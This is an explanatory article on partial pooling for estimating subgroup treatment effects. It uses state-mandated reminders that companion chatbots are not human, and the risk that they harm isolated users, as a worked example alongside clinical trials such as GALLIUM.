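# Partial pooling of subgroup effects: estimating which users an AI safety intervention helps or harms

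## Why an average effect can hide harm to some users

Partial pooling is a statistical method for estimating an effect in several groups at once. It fits one model to all the groups, so each group's estimate rests partly on its own data and partly on data from the other groups. Most of the evidence on the method comes from clinical trials, where doctors want to know whether a treatment that works on average also works for the oldest or sickest patients. People who run AI systems face the same question about safety interventions, which are changes to a deployed system meant to reduce harm to its users, such as a reminder, a guardrail or a crisis message. An intervention can help most users and harm a few, and those few may form a group too small to judge from its own data alone.

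### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Several US states now require one such intervention for companion chatbots, which are AI systems that keep up a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Operators must periodically remind some or all users that they are not talking to a person.

New York's statute, *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires operators of AI companions to notify all users at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. A separate State Senate bill would require the notice to add that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", which is harder for a lonely person to read and is not in the enacted statute.

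California's SB 243 requires the three-hour reminders only for users whom the operator knows to be minors (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. An earlier version would have reminded every user, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed another bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). It deletes the three-hour rule and, from 1 July 2027, requires a notice to children "reinforced periodically during extended interactions", with no fixed interval, plus a default limit of one hour per session (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The deletion has no delayed date of its own, so it probably applies from 1 January 2027, which would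 leave California with neither rule for six months.

Washington's law, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) gives the same figures. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws, nine of which take effect only in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) groups Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island with New York by reminder interval, and Connecticut with Washington, while Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require reminders only for minors. The New York, California and Washington laws distinguish users only by age, if at all, so an isolated adult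 gets the same reminders as any other adult.

Reminders are meant to keep users from becoming attached to an AI. New York lawmaker Alex Bores argued in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that people begin to treat an AI as a human even when they know what it is, and that reminders interrupt this process. The Washington State Legislature gave a similar reason, finding that long, emotionally adaptive conversations can blur the line between human and machine, especially for minors, and lead to emotional dependency. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) called for frequent reminders during the conversation on the grounds that a one-time disclosure is not enough.

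In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users a chatbot is not human could backfire. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that several studies found that people who feel connected to a chatbot know it is not human and grow attached anyway. That knowledge may even encourage attachment, because people confide in a chatbot when they expect no judgement or gossip from a machine, and confiding strengthens a bond. A reminder could then increase the dependence that lawmakers want to prevent.

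Reminders that a chatbot is not human could also hurt users who draw comfort from it and are sad that it is not a person. Telling an isolated user that their one source of support is not human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone", Laestadius said in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. The two researchers fear that, in the worst case, a reminder could prompt thoughts of suicide as a way to "join" the chatbot. One young person expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

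Without a trial, it is hard to say how much of this holds. Awareness did not prevent some users in those studies from becoming attached, but the studies don't show how attached the same people would be with more reminders or none. Bores had already granted that users know, so the disagreement is over how the interruption affects them. The argument about suicide rests on very few deaths, and for two of them Campos-Castillo leaves open whether outside stress and mental health struggles led to both the chatbot use and the wish for another reality.

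Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not call for an end to reminders, but they expect the harm to depend on the user and the moment. A reminder may distress someone who came to the chatbot out of loneliness and have little effect on someone in a less emotional conversation. An average effect cannot test this claim because it does not show how the effect differs between users.

### What the average leaves out

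Suppose that both camps are right, about different people. The example uses invented numbers. Take a wellbeing score and count it in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread from person to person. Reminders raise the score by 0.10 standard deviations for 90% of users and lower it by 0.15 for the other 10%, who are socially isolated. The average change is

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × (−0.15) = 0.09 − 0.015 = +0.075.

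The intervention leaves one user in ten worse off, and each of them loses more than any other user gains. A company that looks only at the average effect would still conclude that the intervention is useful.

Each of these figures is a treatment effect, the difference an intervention makes to an outcome compared with not having it. A positive effect means the intervention helps. The comparison is essential because an isolated user who feels low after a reminder might have felt just as low without one. Tappin says in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether chatbots do harm depends on what would have happened otherwise.

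Nobody can observe the same user both with and without reminders, so researchers compare groups. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the reminders. With enough users, the two groups are alike in everything else, and the difference between their average scores estimates the average treatment effect. The same comparison works within a subgroup, a set of users who shared a trait before the intervention. If the trial instead measured isolation after three months of reminders, and reminders make some people feel isolated, the "isolated" users in the reminder group would include people who felt isolated because of the reminders. Statisticians call real variation in the treatment effect between subgroups heterogeneity, to distinguish it from variation due to chance.

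Chance is the main obstacle to measuring the harm to isolated users. The standard error of an estimate is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value that chance alone produces. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where n₁ users get reminders and n₀ do not. In a trial with 4,000 users, 400 of them isolated, where half of each group gets reminders, the standard error for the isolated users is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.10, which is two thirds of the size of the harm. Halving the standard error would take four times as many isolated users.

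By convention, researchers call an estimate statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When reminders make no difference, chance still produces such an estimate in 5% of trials. This 5% is the Type I error rate, or how often a method reports an effect or a difference when there is none. Power is how often the method detects one that exists. The numbers for the invented trial are below.

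| What the trial estimates | Users | True value | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on users who are not isolated | 3,600 | +0.10 | 0.033 | 85% |
| Effect on isolated users | 400 | −0.15 | 0.100 | 32% |
| Average effect on everybody | 4,000 | +0.075 | 0.032 | 66% |
| Isolated users' effect minus the others' | 4,000 | −0.25 | 0.105 | 66% |

So the trial has about a one in three chance of detecting the harm to isolated users, and about a one in fifteen chance of estimating a positive effect on them. Reaching the usual 80% power would require about 1,400 isolated users, or 14,000 users in total if one in ten is isolated.

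Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that users' outcomes are independent. Users often come in clusters, groups of people whose outcomes are similar because they share a setting. In a trial of reminders that recruits pupils from 20 schools, pupils at the same school sit exams in the same week and hear the same rumours about the chatbot. A hundred pupils from one school therefore provide less information than a hundred pupils from a hundred schools, and the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

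### One estimate per group, or one for everybody

The simplest way to look for harm is to analyse each group separately. The separate estimates are unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the trial, each group's estimates would average out to that group's true effect. But a company runs the trial once, and an estimate from 400 people can be far from the group's true effect.

Dividing users into more groups makes this worse. Suppose the 4,000 users are split into 20 subgroups of 200, by age, sex, region and so on, and reminders help every subgroup by exactly 0.075. Each subgroup's estimate then has a standard error of 0.14. On average, the lowest of the 20 estimates will be about −0.19 and the highest about +0.34. An analyst looking for the worst-off group would typically find an apparent loss bigger than the real harm to isolated users in the first example, even though reminders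 harmed none of the subgroups. Significance tests offer limited protection. If reminders had no effect on anybody, 20 separate tests would still produce at least one significant result 64% of the time.

Complete pooling, the opposite extreme, gives everyone the same estimate, which in the example is +0.075 with a standard error of only 0.032. This is nearly right for the majority, whose true effect is +0.10. For isolated users, it is off by 0.225 and has the wrong sign. A bigger trial does not correct this error, because more data only makes the estimate of the average more precise.

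For a small group, a pooled estimate can be more accurate than a separate one. The separate estimate for isolated users has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.10, whatever their true effect is. The pooled estimate has a smaller typical error when their true effect is within about 0.095 of the overall average, and a larger one when it is further away. If isolated users gained only a little less than others, the analyst would get a more accurate estimate by ignoring their isolation. Choosing the better method therefore requires knowing how much the groups' true effects differ, which the trial was supposed to find out.

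### Testing whether two groups differ

Testing each group for significance and comparing the results is a common shortcut, but it can make identical estimates look like different effects. Suppose the trial estimates an effect of +0.10 both for isolated users and for everyone else. The isolated group is smaller, so its standard error is larger. Its estimate is only one standard error from zero and is not significant, while the estimate for the other users is three standard errors from zero and is significant. Comparing only these significance results could lead a reader to conclude that reminders work for most people but not for isolated users.

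If reminders truly helped both groups by 0.10, about 71% of trials this size would show a significant effect in the large group but not in the small one.

An interaction test compares the groups directly. The analyst subtracts one treatment effect from the other and divides by the standard error of the difference, √(0.10² + 0.033²) = 0.105. If both estimates are +0.10, the difference is zero, so there is no evidence that isolation changes the treatment effect. When the true effects are equal, the test gives a false positive in 5% of trials.

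The interaction test has low power. In the reminder example it detects the difference between the two effects 66% of the time, but its power is that high because the effects point in opposite directions, which makes the difference large. If reminders had no effect on isolated users, the difference would shrink to 0.10 and the power to about 16%. A significant result would not prove harm either, since isolated users could benefit less than others and still benefit.

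An analyst might report separate estimates if the interaction test is significant and a single average if it is not. In the reminder example, the test would not be significant in about a third of trials, and the analyst would then report a gain of around 0.075 for isolated users, who actually lose 0.15. In the remaining trials, isolated users would get their own estimate, but it would have all the noise of a 400-person group and would usually exaggerate the gap, because the test is most likely to be significant when chance has widened the observed gap between groups. Partial pooling instead moves each group's estimate part of the way toward the common average, by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimate is and how much the groups appear to differ.

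## How partial pooling estimates an effect for each group

A trial directly measures the noise in each group's estimate as a standard error. With only a few groups, it is hard to measure how much the true effects vary between them, and the partially pooled estimate for a small group can depend heavily on that variation.

### The two-level model

The standard model has one level for the noise and another for the real differences. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, describe it for meta-analysis, where the groups are separate trials of the same treatment. It works the same way for groups of users within one trial:

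yₖ ~ N(θₖ, sₖ²)

θₖ ~ N(μ, τ²)

N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. In the first line, yₖ is the estimate for group k, sₖ is its standard error, and θₖ is the group's unobserved true effect. In the second line, the true effects vary around a common average μ with standard deviation τ (tau), called the between-group standard deviation. The second line also treats the groups as exchangeable, which means that nothing known before seeing the data indicates which groups will have larger effects.

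Suppose for now that μ and τ are known. The second line is then the prior for θₖ, the distribution that describes it before the trial. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed estimate, and the result is proportional to

exp(−(yₖ − θₖ)² / 2sₖ²) × exp(−(θₖ − μ)² / 2τ²).

Collecting the terms that contain θₖ gives another normal curve, the posterior, which describes θₖ after the trial. Its mean is an average of yₖ and μ, each weighted by one over its variance:

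(yₖ/sₖ² + μ/τ²) / (1/sₖ² + 1/τ²).

Multiplying top and bottom by sₖ²τ² gives the usual form:

pooled estimate = wₖyₖ + (1 − wₖ)μ, where wₖ = τ² / (τ² + sₖ²).

The weight wₖ is the share of the variance in group k's estimate that comes from real differences between groups. If the standard error equals τ, the estimate moves halfway to the average, μ. This movement is called shrinkage. A very large group has a small standard error and a weight near 1, so its estimate barely moves. If τ is zero, every weight is zero, which is complete pooling. If τ is very large, every weight is close to 1 and the groups are effectively analysed separately. When μ and τ are known, the posterior variance is wₖsₖ², so the pooled estimate is always more precise than the separate one.

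Mark Rothmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, illustrates this reasoning with an everyday example in *Use of Bayesian Hierarchical Models in the Presentation of Subgroup Analyses* (2021). A doctor has tried a new drug on two men and two women, and the next patient is a woman. The doctor would probably draw on all four cases but give more weight to the women. Once the doctor had treated a few hundred women, the men's results would hardly matter.

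In practice μ is unknown too. Combining the two lines of the model gives yₖ ~ N(μ, sₖ² + τ²), so the best estimate of μ is an average of the yₖ with weights 1/(sₖ² + τ²). Large groups count for more, but when τ is large all groups count almost equally, because extra users in one group don't help estimate how the other groups differ. The uncertainty in μ adds (1 − wₖ)² / Σ(1/(sⱼ² + τ²)) to the posterior variance of group k's effect, where the sum is over all groups.

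### An example with four groups

A larger invented trial of reminders has 14,500 users, each in only one of four groups. Effects are on the same wellbeing scale as before. The −0.15 for isolated users is now the observed effect, and their true effect is unknown. Suppose τ is 0.08.

| Group | Users | Own estimate (standard error) | Weight w | Pooled estimate (posterior standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
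| General adults | 10,000 | +0.10 (0.02) | 0.94 | +0.098 (0.020) |
| Students | 2,500 | +0.12 (0.04) | 0.80 | +0.108 (0.037) |
| Older adults | 1,600 | +0.06 (0.05) | 0.72 | +0.060 (0.044) |
| Isolated users | 400 | −0.15 (0.10) | 0.39 | −0.021 (0.069) |

The common average comes first. For general adults, 1/(0.02² + 0.08²) is 147. The corresponding figures for the other groups are 125, 112 and 61, so

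μ = (147 × 0.10 + 125 × 0.12 + 112 × 0.06 − 61 × 0.15) / 445 = 0.061.

For isolated users the weight is 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.01) = 0.39, and the pooled estimate is

0.39 × (−0.15) + 0.61 × 0.061 = −0.021.

Pooling shrinks the estimated loss for isolated users from 0.15 to 0.02. It also lowers the probability of harm from 93% to 62% (harm means that the true effect is below zero). The 93% assumes that every effect was equally likely beforehand and uses only the isolated users' own data, where the estimate is 1.5 standard errors below zero. After pooling, the estimate is 0.31 posterior standard deviations below zero. The estimates for the other groups hardly change.

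If τ is instead 0.20, the average μ falls to 0.041 and the isolated users' weight rises to 0.80. Their pooled estimate is then −0.11, with an 89% probability of harm.

With τ at 0.08, a true effect of −0.15 would lie more than two and a half between-group standard deviations below the average, so chance is a good explanation for much of the gap. With τ at 0.20, it would lie about one standard deviation below, which is not unusual. The same data can therefore give a company an ambiguous result or a serious warning, depending largely on the choice of τ.

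### Where the method came from

The theory behind shrinkage began in the 1950s, when the statistician Charles Stein found that for estimating three or more averages together, there is a better method than using each sample's own average. In 1961 he and Willard James published an estimator whose expected total squared error is lower than that of the sample averages, whatever the true averages are. This holds even when the quantities are unrelated.

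Efron and Morris applied Stein's idea to real data in 1975. They used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 turns at bat to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. Shrinking the early averages toward their common average cut the squared error by more than half. Shrinkage did about as well when they estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection.

Stein's guarantee covers only the total error across players or groups of users, so pooling can make the estimate worse for a group that really is unusual. If the true effects in the reminder example equaled the four separate estimates, then with τ at 0.08 the pooled estimate for isolated users would have a typical error of about 0.14, compared with 0.10 for their separate estimate.

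The best-known use of partial pooling with treatment effects is by Rubin (1981), in *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments*. Eight schools had each run a randomised experiment on coaching for the SAT, a US college admissions test. Rubin estimated all eight effects together, partly to get a better estimate for the school with the largest observed effect, which was probably due in part to good luck. Jones and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian models for subgroup analysis in clinical trials*, explored shrinkage for patient subgroups as an alternative to significance tests. The mathematics is the same for schools and patient subgroups, but it is less obvious that an old patient and a young one are as interchangeable as two schools.

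### Estimating τ from a few groups

Noise makes the estimates differ more than the true effects do. An analyst estimates τ by measuring how widely the estimates vary and removing the variation expected from their standard errors. This works well with many groups but can fail badly with four.

Three standard methods give different estimates of τ for the reminder example. Restricted maximum likelihood, which picks the τ that best fits the observed differences, gives zero. The DerSimonian–Laird method gives 0.05 and the Paule–Mandel method 0.09. Both compare the observed spread with the spread expected from chance, but they weight the groups differently. The isolated users' pooled estimate would be +0.09, +0.03 or −0.03, respectively. An analyst who used the software's default method could therefore report a gain or a loss without realizing that the result depended on the method.

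The methods give different results because most of the evidence that the effects differ comes from one noisy group, isolated users. They account for about 85% of the total squared distance between the estimates and their average, measured in standard errors. If all four true effects were equal, chance would produce a total at least this large in about 7% of trials. The four estimates are only about four times as probable if τ is zero as if it is 0.20. Adding a thousand isolated users would make the estimate of their own effect much more precise, but would improve the estimate of τ less, because the trial would still have only four groups.

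With two groups the problem is worse, because there is only one difference to learn from. Turner, Turkova and colleagues (2022), in *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials*, faced this in ODYSSEY, a trial of HIV treatment with 707 older children and 85 younger ones. Before anyone knew the older children's results, they asked 13 specialists how much weight those results should get in the analysis of the younger children. The median answer was 78%, compared with about 90% if the two groups had simply been merged. Borrowing that much raised the planned analysis's power to 84%, from 20% with the younger children alone. The gain depends on the specialists' belief that the two groups respond similarly, and the trial could provide little evidence on whether they do. A company that divides its users into "isolated" and "everyone else" would have the same problem.

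### Choosing a prior for τ

A Bayesian analysis gives τ its own prior, updates it with the data, and averages the results over the values of τ that remain plausible. This accounts for uncertainty about τ, which analysts ignore if they treat an estimate of zero as the truth. But when there are few groups, the data barely change the prior, so the result depends on which prior the analyst chose.

One popular prior for τ is the half-normal distribution, the right-hand half of a normal curve centred on zero. Small values of τ are the most likely under this prior, and its scale determines how quickly larger values become implausible. The table shows results for the four-group example under several priors.

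| Prior for τ | Pooled estimate for isolated users | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.05 | +0.05 | 18% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.10 | +0.02 | 35% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.50 | −0.03 | 54% |
| Flat (all values equally likely) | −0.03 | 56% |

All four probabilities of harm are below the 62% from fixing τ at 0.08, because averaging includes values of τ close to zero, where the model gives isolated users about the same benefit as everyone else. The first two priors would lead a reader to think that reminders probably help isolated users, even though those users' own data gave a 93% probability of harm.

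None of these priors is absurd. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to set the scale to the effect the trial was designed to detect, or to half that effect. If the designers of the reminder trial had planned for an effect of 0.10, those scales would be 0.10 and 0.05, the two that make harm look unlikely. Wolbers and colleagues prefer the larger scale as a default.

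The scale of 0.50 comes from meta-analyses of log odds ratios. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) uses it, which puts the median τ at about 0.34, with a 95% range from 0.016 to 1.12. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) also mentions it. This scale is sensible for trials in which a treatment can double or halve the odds of an event. For a wellbeing score with effects of around 0.10, the same prior implies that groups typically differ by several times the average effect. Analysts therefore can't safely copy a scale between fields, because a prior that is vague for one outcome can be strongly informative for another.

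Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, used Rubin's eight schools to show how a supposedly neutral prior can dominate the result. He first refitted the data with a flat prior and found support for values of τ up to about 20 points on a test scored from 200 to 800. He then tried an inverse-gamma prior, which was popular at the time because it made the computation easy. This prior had most of its probability between 0.5 and 5 points, and the posterior for τ almost reproduced it. The schools' estimated effects were pulled together much more strongly, mainly because of the prior.

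Gelman then kept only the first three schools. The flat prior left a long tail of implausibly large values of τ, which would mean too little shrinkage. A half-Cauchy prior, which peaks at zero like a half-normal but falls off more slowly, removed most of the tail. He recommended a flat prior when there are at least about five groups, and a half-Cauchy or a related "half-t" prior when there are fewer. His default later changed, and a post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), favoured a half-normal with a scale of 1.

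Röver and colleagues also advise against the inverse-gamma prior because it assumes that τ can't be zero, even though estimates can differ by chance alone. The simulation results in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) were more favorable to it. Half-t priors estimated τ with less bias in most settings, but inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals that contained the true value about as often.

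The choice also matters in official analyses. Rothmann used the gamma version of this prior for LEADER, a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide. The outcome was a hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in two groups. Here, a ratio below 1 means fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events with liraglutide. The overall ratio was 0.87. Partial pooling moved the estimate for Asia from 0.62 to 0.80 and the estimate for North America from 1.01 to 0.94. On the logarithmic scale that the model uses, Asia moved about three quarters of the way to the overall result and North America about half. Asia moved further because its estimate was much noisier. With only four regions, the prior may also have affected how far both estimates moved.

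Röver and colleagues argue that overestimating τ is often less harmful than underestimating it, because it keeps the results closer to the separate analyses. For a company watching for harm, overestimating τ preserves more of any sign of harm in a small group's data, but also more of the noise.

### One trait at a time, or all of them together

Real subgroups overlap, unlike the four groups in the example. An isolated 17-year-old who lives in Washington belongs to three subgroups. Analysts handle this overlap in two ways.

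A one-way model covers a single trait, so an analyst fits one model to the age groups, another to the levels of isolation and a third to the states. Each is a version of the two-level model, usually with a half-normal prior for τ. Most traits have only two to five levels, which leaves very few groups for estimating τ. In a one-way model, the effect of one trait can also appear as an effect of another. Suppose that reminders harm isolated users and that age itself makes no difference. If older users are more often isolated, a model of age alone will estimate a smaller benefit for older users.

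A global model is a regression that includes all the traits at once. Each subgroup has a coefficient βₖ, which is how far the treatment effect shifts for users in that subgroup. The model shrinks these coefficients toward zero, which moves each subgroup's effect toward the overall effect. Because the model compares users who share some traits and differ in others, it has a better chance of separating shifts due to isolation from shifts due to age. To estimate the effect for isolated users, the analyst uses the fitted model to predict each isolated user's outcome with and without reminders, then averages the differences.

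A global model often has 10 to 30 coefficients, so there is more information about how much they vary. But it has to treat them all as exchangeable, even when one is a difference between men and women and another is a difference between countries. Wolbers and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is stronger and less plausible than the one behind a one-way model. A global model also needs data on individual users, whereas a basic one-way model needs only each subgroup's estimate and standard error.

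Global models often use a different prior, the regularised horseshoe. The normal prior in a one-way model has one τ for all groups, so if most groups are alike, τ is small and the one exceptional group gets pulled in with the rest. The horseshoe gives every coefficient its own multiplier λₖ as well:

βₖ ~ N(0, τ²λ̃ₖ²), where λ̃ₖ² = c²λₖ² / (c² + τ²λₖ²).

The shared τ pulls all the coefficients toward zero. The multipliers λₖ have half-Cauchy priors, which occasionally produce very large values, so a coefficient with strong support in the data can stay far from zero. The constant c limits the prior standard deviation of βₖ, which is about τλₖ when τλₖ is small compared with c and levels off at c as τλₖ grows.

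Figures from Wolbers and colleagues show how the two priors differ. For a trial designed to detect an effect of 0.30 on the logarithmic scale, a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.30 gives a median coefficient of about 0.11 and a 5% chance of one larger than about 0.65. The tightest horseshoe they tried gives a median of 0.02 but a 5% chance of a coefficient larger than 0.68. Under this prior, most subgroups are likely to be practically identical but a few may be very different, which is close to the worry about reminders.

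In simulated clinical trials, both kinds of model had overall errors 8% to 43% smaller than those of separate estimates. Neither kind was clearly better. The global models were less sensitive to the choice of prior, but their estimates were more biased for the subgroups that differed most from the average.

### When apparent harm becomes apparent benefit

The GALLIUM trial shows how much these choices can matter. Its 1,202 patients had follicular lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and all received chemotherapy, half with the newer drug obinutuzumab and half with the older drug rituximab. The hazard ratio for the cancer getting worse or the patient dying was 0.66 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.85), a clear benefit for the newer drug.

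Patients with the lowest risk at the start had a hazard ratio of 1.17 (0.63 to 2.19), which suggests harm, while those at intermediate and high risk had ratios of 0.59 and 0.58. Only 40 of the 245 events occurred in the low-risk group. The interaction test gave a p-value of 0.14, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large in about one trial in seven. No one had given a clinical reason beforehand to expect the drug to work differently in low-risk patients.

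Wolbers and colleagues re-estimated the low-risk group's hazard ratio with both kinds of model and three priors for each:

| Model | Loosest prior | Middle prior | Tightest prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, half-normal prior | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Global, horseshoe prior | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

All six estimates are below 1, so an apparent harm has become an apparent benefit. The size of the benefit varies from a ratio of 0.89, which is a modest improvement, to 0.68, which is close to the result for the whole trial. In the one-way model, changing only the prior moves the estimate between 0.72 and 0.89.

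*Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same data, reports a hazard ratio of 0.74 for the low-risk patients from a global model, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.54. On the logarithmic scale, the interval extends about twice as far from the estimate toward harm as toward benefit, which reflects the low-risk patients' own results. A doctor who saw only the 0.74 would not know that the newer drug might still make these patients worse.

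Every analysis used the same outcomes for the low-risk patients, so the evidence that moved their estimate below 1 came from other patients. Borrowing that evidence was reasonable in GALLIUM because a surprising result from 40 events, with no theory behind it, is often due to chance. The case for borrowing is weaker for reminders, because Laestadius and Campos-Castillo gave reasons before any trial to expect isolated users to react worse than others, so a bad result in that group would not be surprising. The software from Wolbers and colleagues lets an analyst exempt such a subgroup from shrinkage, but the subgroup's estimate is then as noisy as it would be without partial pooling.

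## False alarms and missed harms under partial pooling

In GALLIUM, partial pooling turned an apparent harm to low-risk patients into an apparent benefit. Nobody can tell from that one trial whether this was a correction or a mistake, because the true effect on these patients is unknown. Statisticians instead work out how often a method goes wrong over many trials, either with a formula or by simulating trials with true effects they have chosen.

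When reminders affect nobody, partial pooling usually reduces false reports of an effect in some group. But when reminders help most groups and do nothing for one, pooling can make false reports of benefit for that group much more common. When reminders harm a single group, pooling often hides the harm. People who disagree about whether pooling causes false alarms are often thinking of different cases.

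### Error rates for one small group

Take the isolated users from the four-group example. Their own estimate y has a standard error s of 0.10 and, with τ at 0.08, a weight w of 0.39. Suppose that μ and τ are known. The pooled estimate is then wy + (1 − w)μ, and its posterior standard deviation is s√w. The company reports a benefit if the 95% interval lies entirely above zero, which happens when

wy + (1 − w)μ > 1.96s√w.

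Solving for y gives the result that the isolated users' own data must reach:

y > 1.96s/√w − (1 − w)μ/w.

If reminders have no effect on isolated users, y varies around zero with standard deviation s. The probability of falsely reporting a benefit is therefore

1 − Φ(1.96/√w − (1 − w)μ/(ws)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Without pooling, w is 1 and the probability is the usual 2.5%.

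Pooling affects this probability in two opposite ways. The term 1.96/√w raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.14, because pooling multiplies the group's own estimate by w but the interval's width only by √w. The term with μ lowers the threshold when the average effect is positive, because the model treats a benefit to other users as evidence of a benefit to isolated users.

For harm, a positive average raises the bar further. If the true effect is θ, the probability of reporting harm is

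Φ(−1.96/√w − (1 − w)μ/(ws) − θ/s).

| Analysis of isolated users | False report of benefit (true effect 0) | False report of harm (true effect 0) | Detection of harm (true effect −0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2.5% | 2.5% | 32% |
| Pooled, μ = 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Pooled, μ = 0.061 | 1.4% | 0.002% | 0.5% |
| Pooled, μ = 0.20 | 50% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

If reminders affect nobody, the average effect μ is zero, and pooling lowers the chance of falsely reporting a benefit in at least one of the four groups from 9.6% to 4.6%. In practice the analyst has to estimate μ, and an estimate that is too high by chance raises the estimates for all four groups.

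The more an intervention helps other users, the more likely the company is to report a benefit for isolated users, even though they gain nothing. The chance of this false report passes 2.5% once the average benefit, μ, exceeds 1.96s√w/(1 + √w), which is 0.075 here. If the average benefit is 0.20, the false report occurs in half of all trials.

Zhou and Ji (2024), in *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*, found the same pattern in simulated trials of one drug in four cancers, with 20 patients each. They set the cutoffs so that a drug that worked in none of the cancers had a 5% chance of at least one false positive. When the drug worked in three cancers, the false positive rate for the fourth was 1.1% without pooling, 8.7% with moderate pooling and 33.9% with strong pooling. Power in the other three cancers also rose, from about 26% without pooling to 44% with moderate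 pooling and 62% with strong pooling.

The last column is the most worrying for a company watching for harm. With μ at 0.061, the isolated users' own estimate has to fall below −0.41 before the company reports harm. The true effect is −0.15, so the estimate would have to fall more than two and a half standard errors below it by chance. If the analyst estimates μ from the same four groups, the isolated users' bad result lowers the average a little, but power still reaches only about 1%. A larger τ helps more, and power is 21% with τ at 0.20 and the average at 0.041. A pooled analysis that reports no harm to a small group is therefore weak evidence that the group is safe.

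### Finding the worst-off group and measuring its effect

Wolbers and colleagues used simulated trials based on GALLIUM to test full Bayesian analyses, which estimate μ and τ from the data. Each trial had 1,000 patients and ten overlapping traits, which defined 25 subgroups, each containing between 15% and 80% of the patients. They ran 1,000 trials in each of four scenarios.

Pooling reduced overall error in every scenario, by 25% to 43% when the drug worked equally well for everyone and by 8% to 13% when the effects varied widely. Giving every subgroup the trial's average result also produced less error than separate estimates in all but the most varied scenario.

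One scenario resembles the worry about reminders. The drug did nothing for one subgroup, which contained 30% of the patients (true hazard ratio 1.00). The true ratio was 0.53 for the other two levels of the same trait and about 0.68 for all other subgroups. The table shows each method's results for the subgroup that the drug did not help. Coverage is the share of repeated trials in which the 95% interval contains the true value.

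| Method | Typical error (log scale) | Coverage | Trials in which this subgroup had the worst estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 0.20 | 95% | 51% |
| One-way, loosest prior | 0.22 | 93% | 63% |
| One-way, middle prior | 0.24 | 89% | 65% |
| One-way, tightest prior | 0.28 | 82% | 67% |
| Global, loosest prior | 0.28 | 81% | 65% |
| Global, middle prior | 0.29 | 81% | 65% |
| Global, tightest prior | 0.31 | 73% | 65% |
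| Complete pooling | 0.41 | 15% | – |

Every pooled method gave this subgroup a less accurate estimate and a less reliable interval than a separate analysis did, but they were better at identifying it as the worst of the 25.

Both can be true because coverage depends on how far an estimate is from the truth, while the ranking depends on how far it is from the other estimates. When each subgroup is analyzed separately, the worst estimate often belongs to a small subgroup that did badly by chance. Pooling moves the noisiest estimates furthest toward the average, so it removes many of these flukes. It also moves the estimate for the subgroup that the drug did not help, but not as far.

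A calculation with round numbers reproduces both results. Benefit is measured as the fall in the logarithm of the hazard, so a hazard ratio of 1 is a benefit of zero and a ratio of 0.67 is a benefit of 0.40. One subgroup has a true benefit of zero and a standard error of 0.20, and a smaller subgroup has a true benefit of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.35. The average benefit is 0.40 and τ is 0.20. The smaller subgroup looks worse than the one with no benefit in 16% of trials with separate estimates, but in only 6% after pooling, because pooling halves the expected gap between the two estimates but removes two thirds of the noise in it. However, pooling also raises the estimate for the subgroup with no benefit by 0.20 on average, and that subgroup's interval contains the true value in only 78% of trials.

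When that interval excludes zero in this calculation, it almost always lies above zero, so the analyst reports a benefit that does not exist. In the simulations, intervals from the tightest global model missed the true value in 27% of trials. Most of those misses were probably also false reports of benefit, since the estimates erred toward benefit on average.

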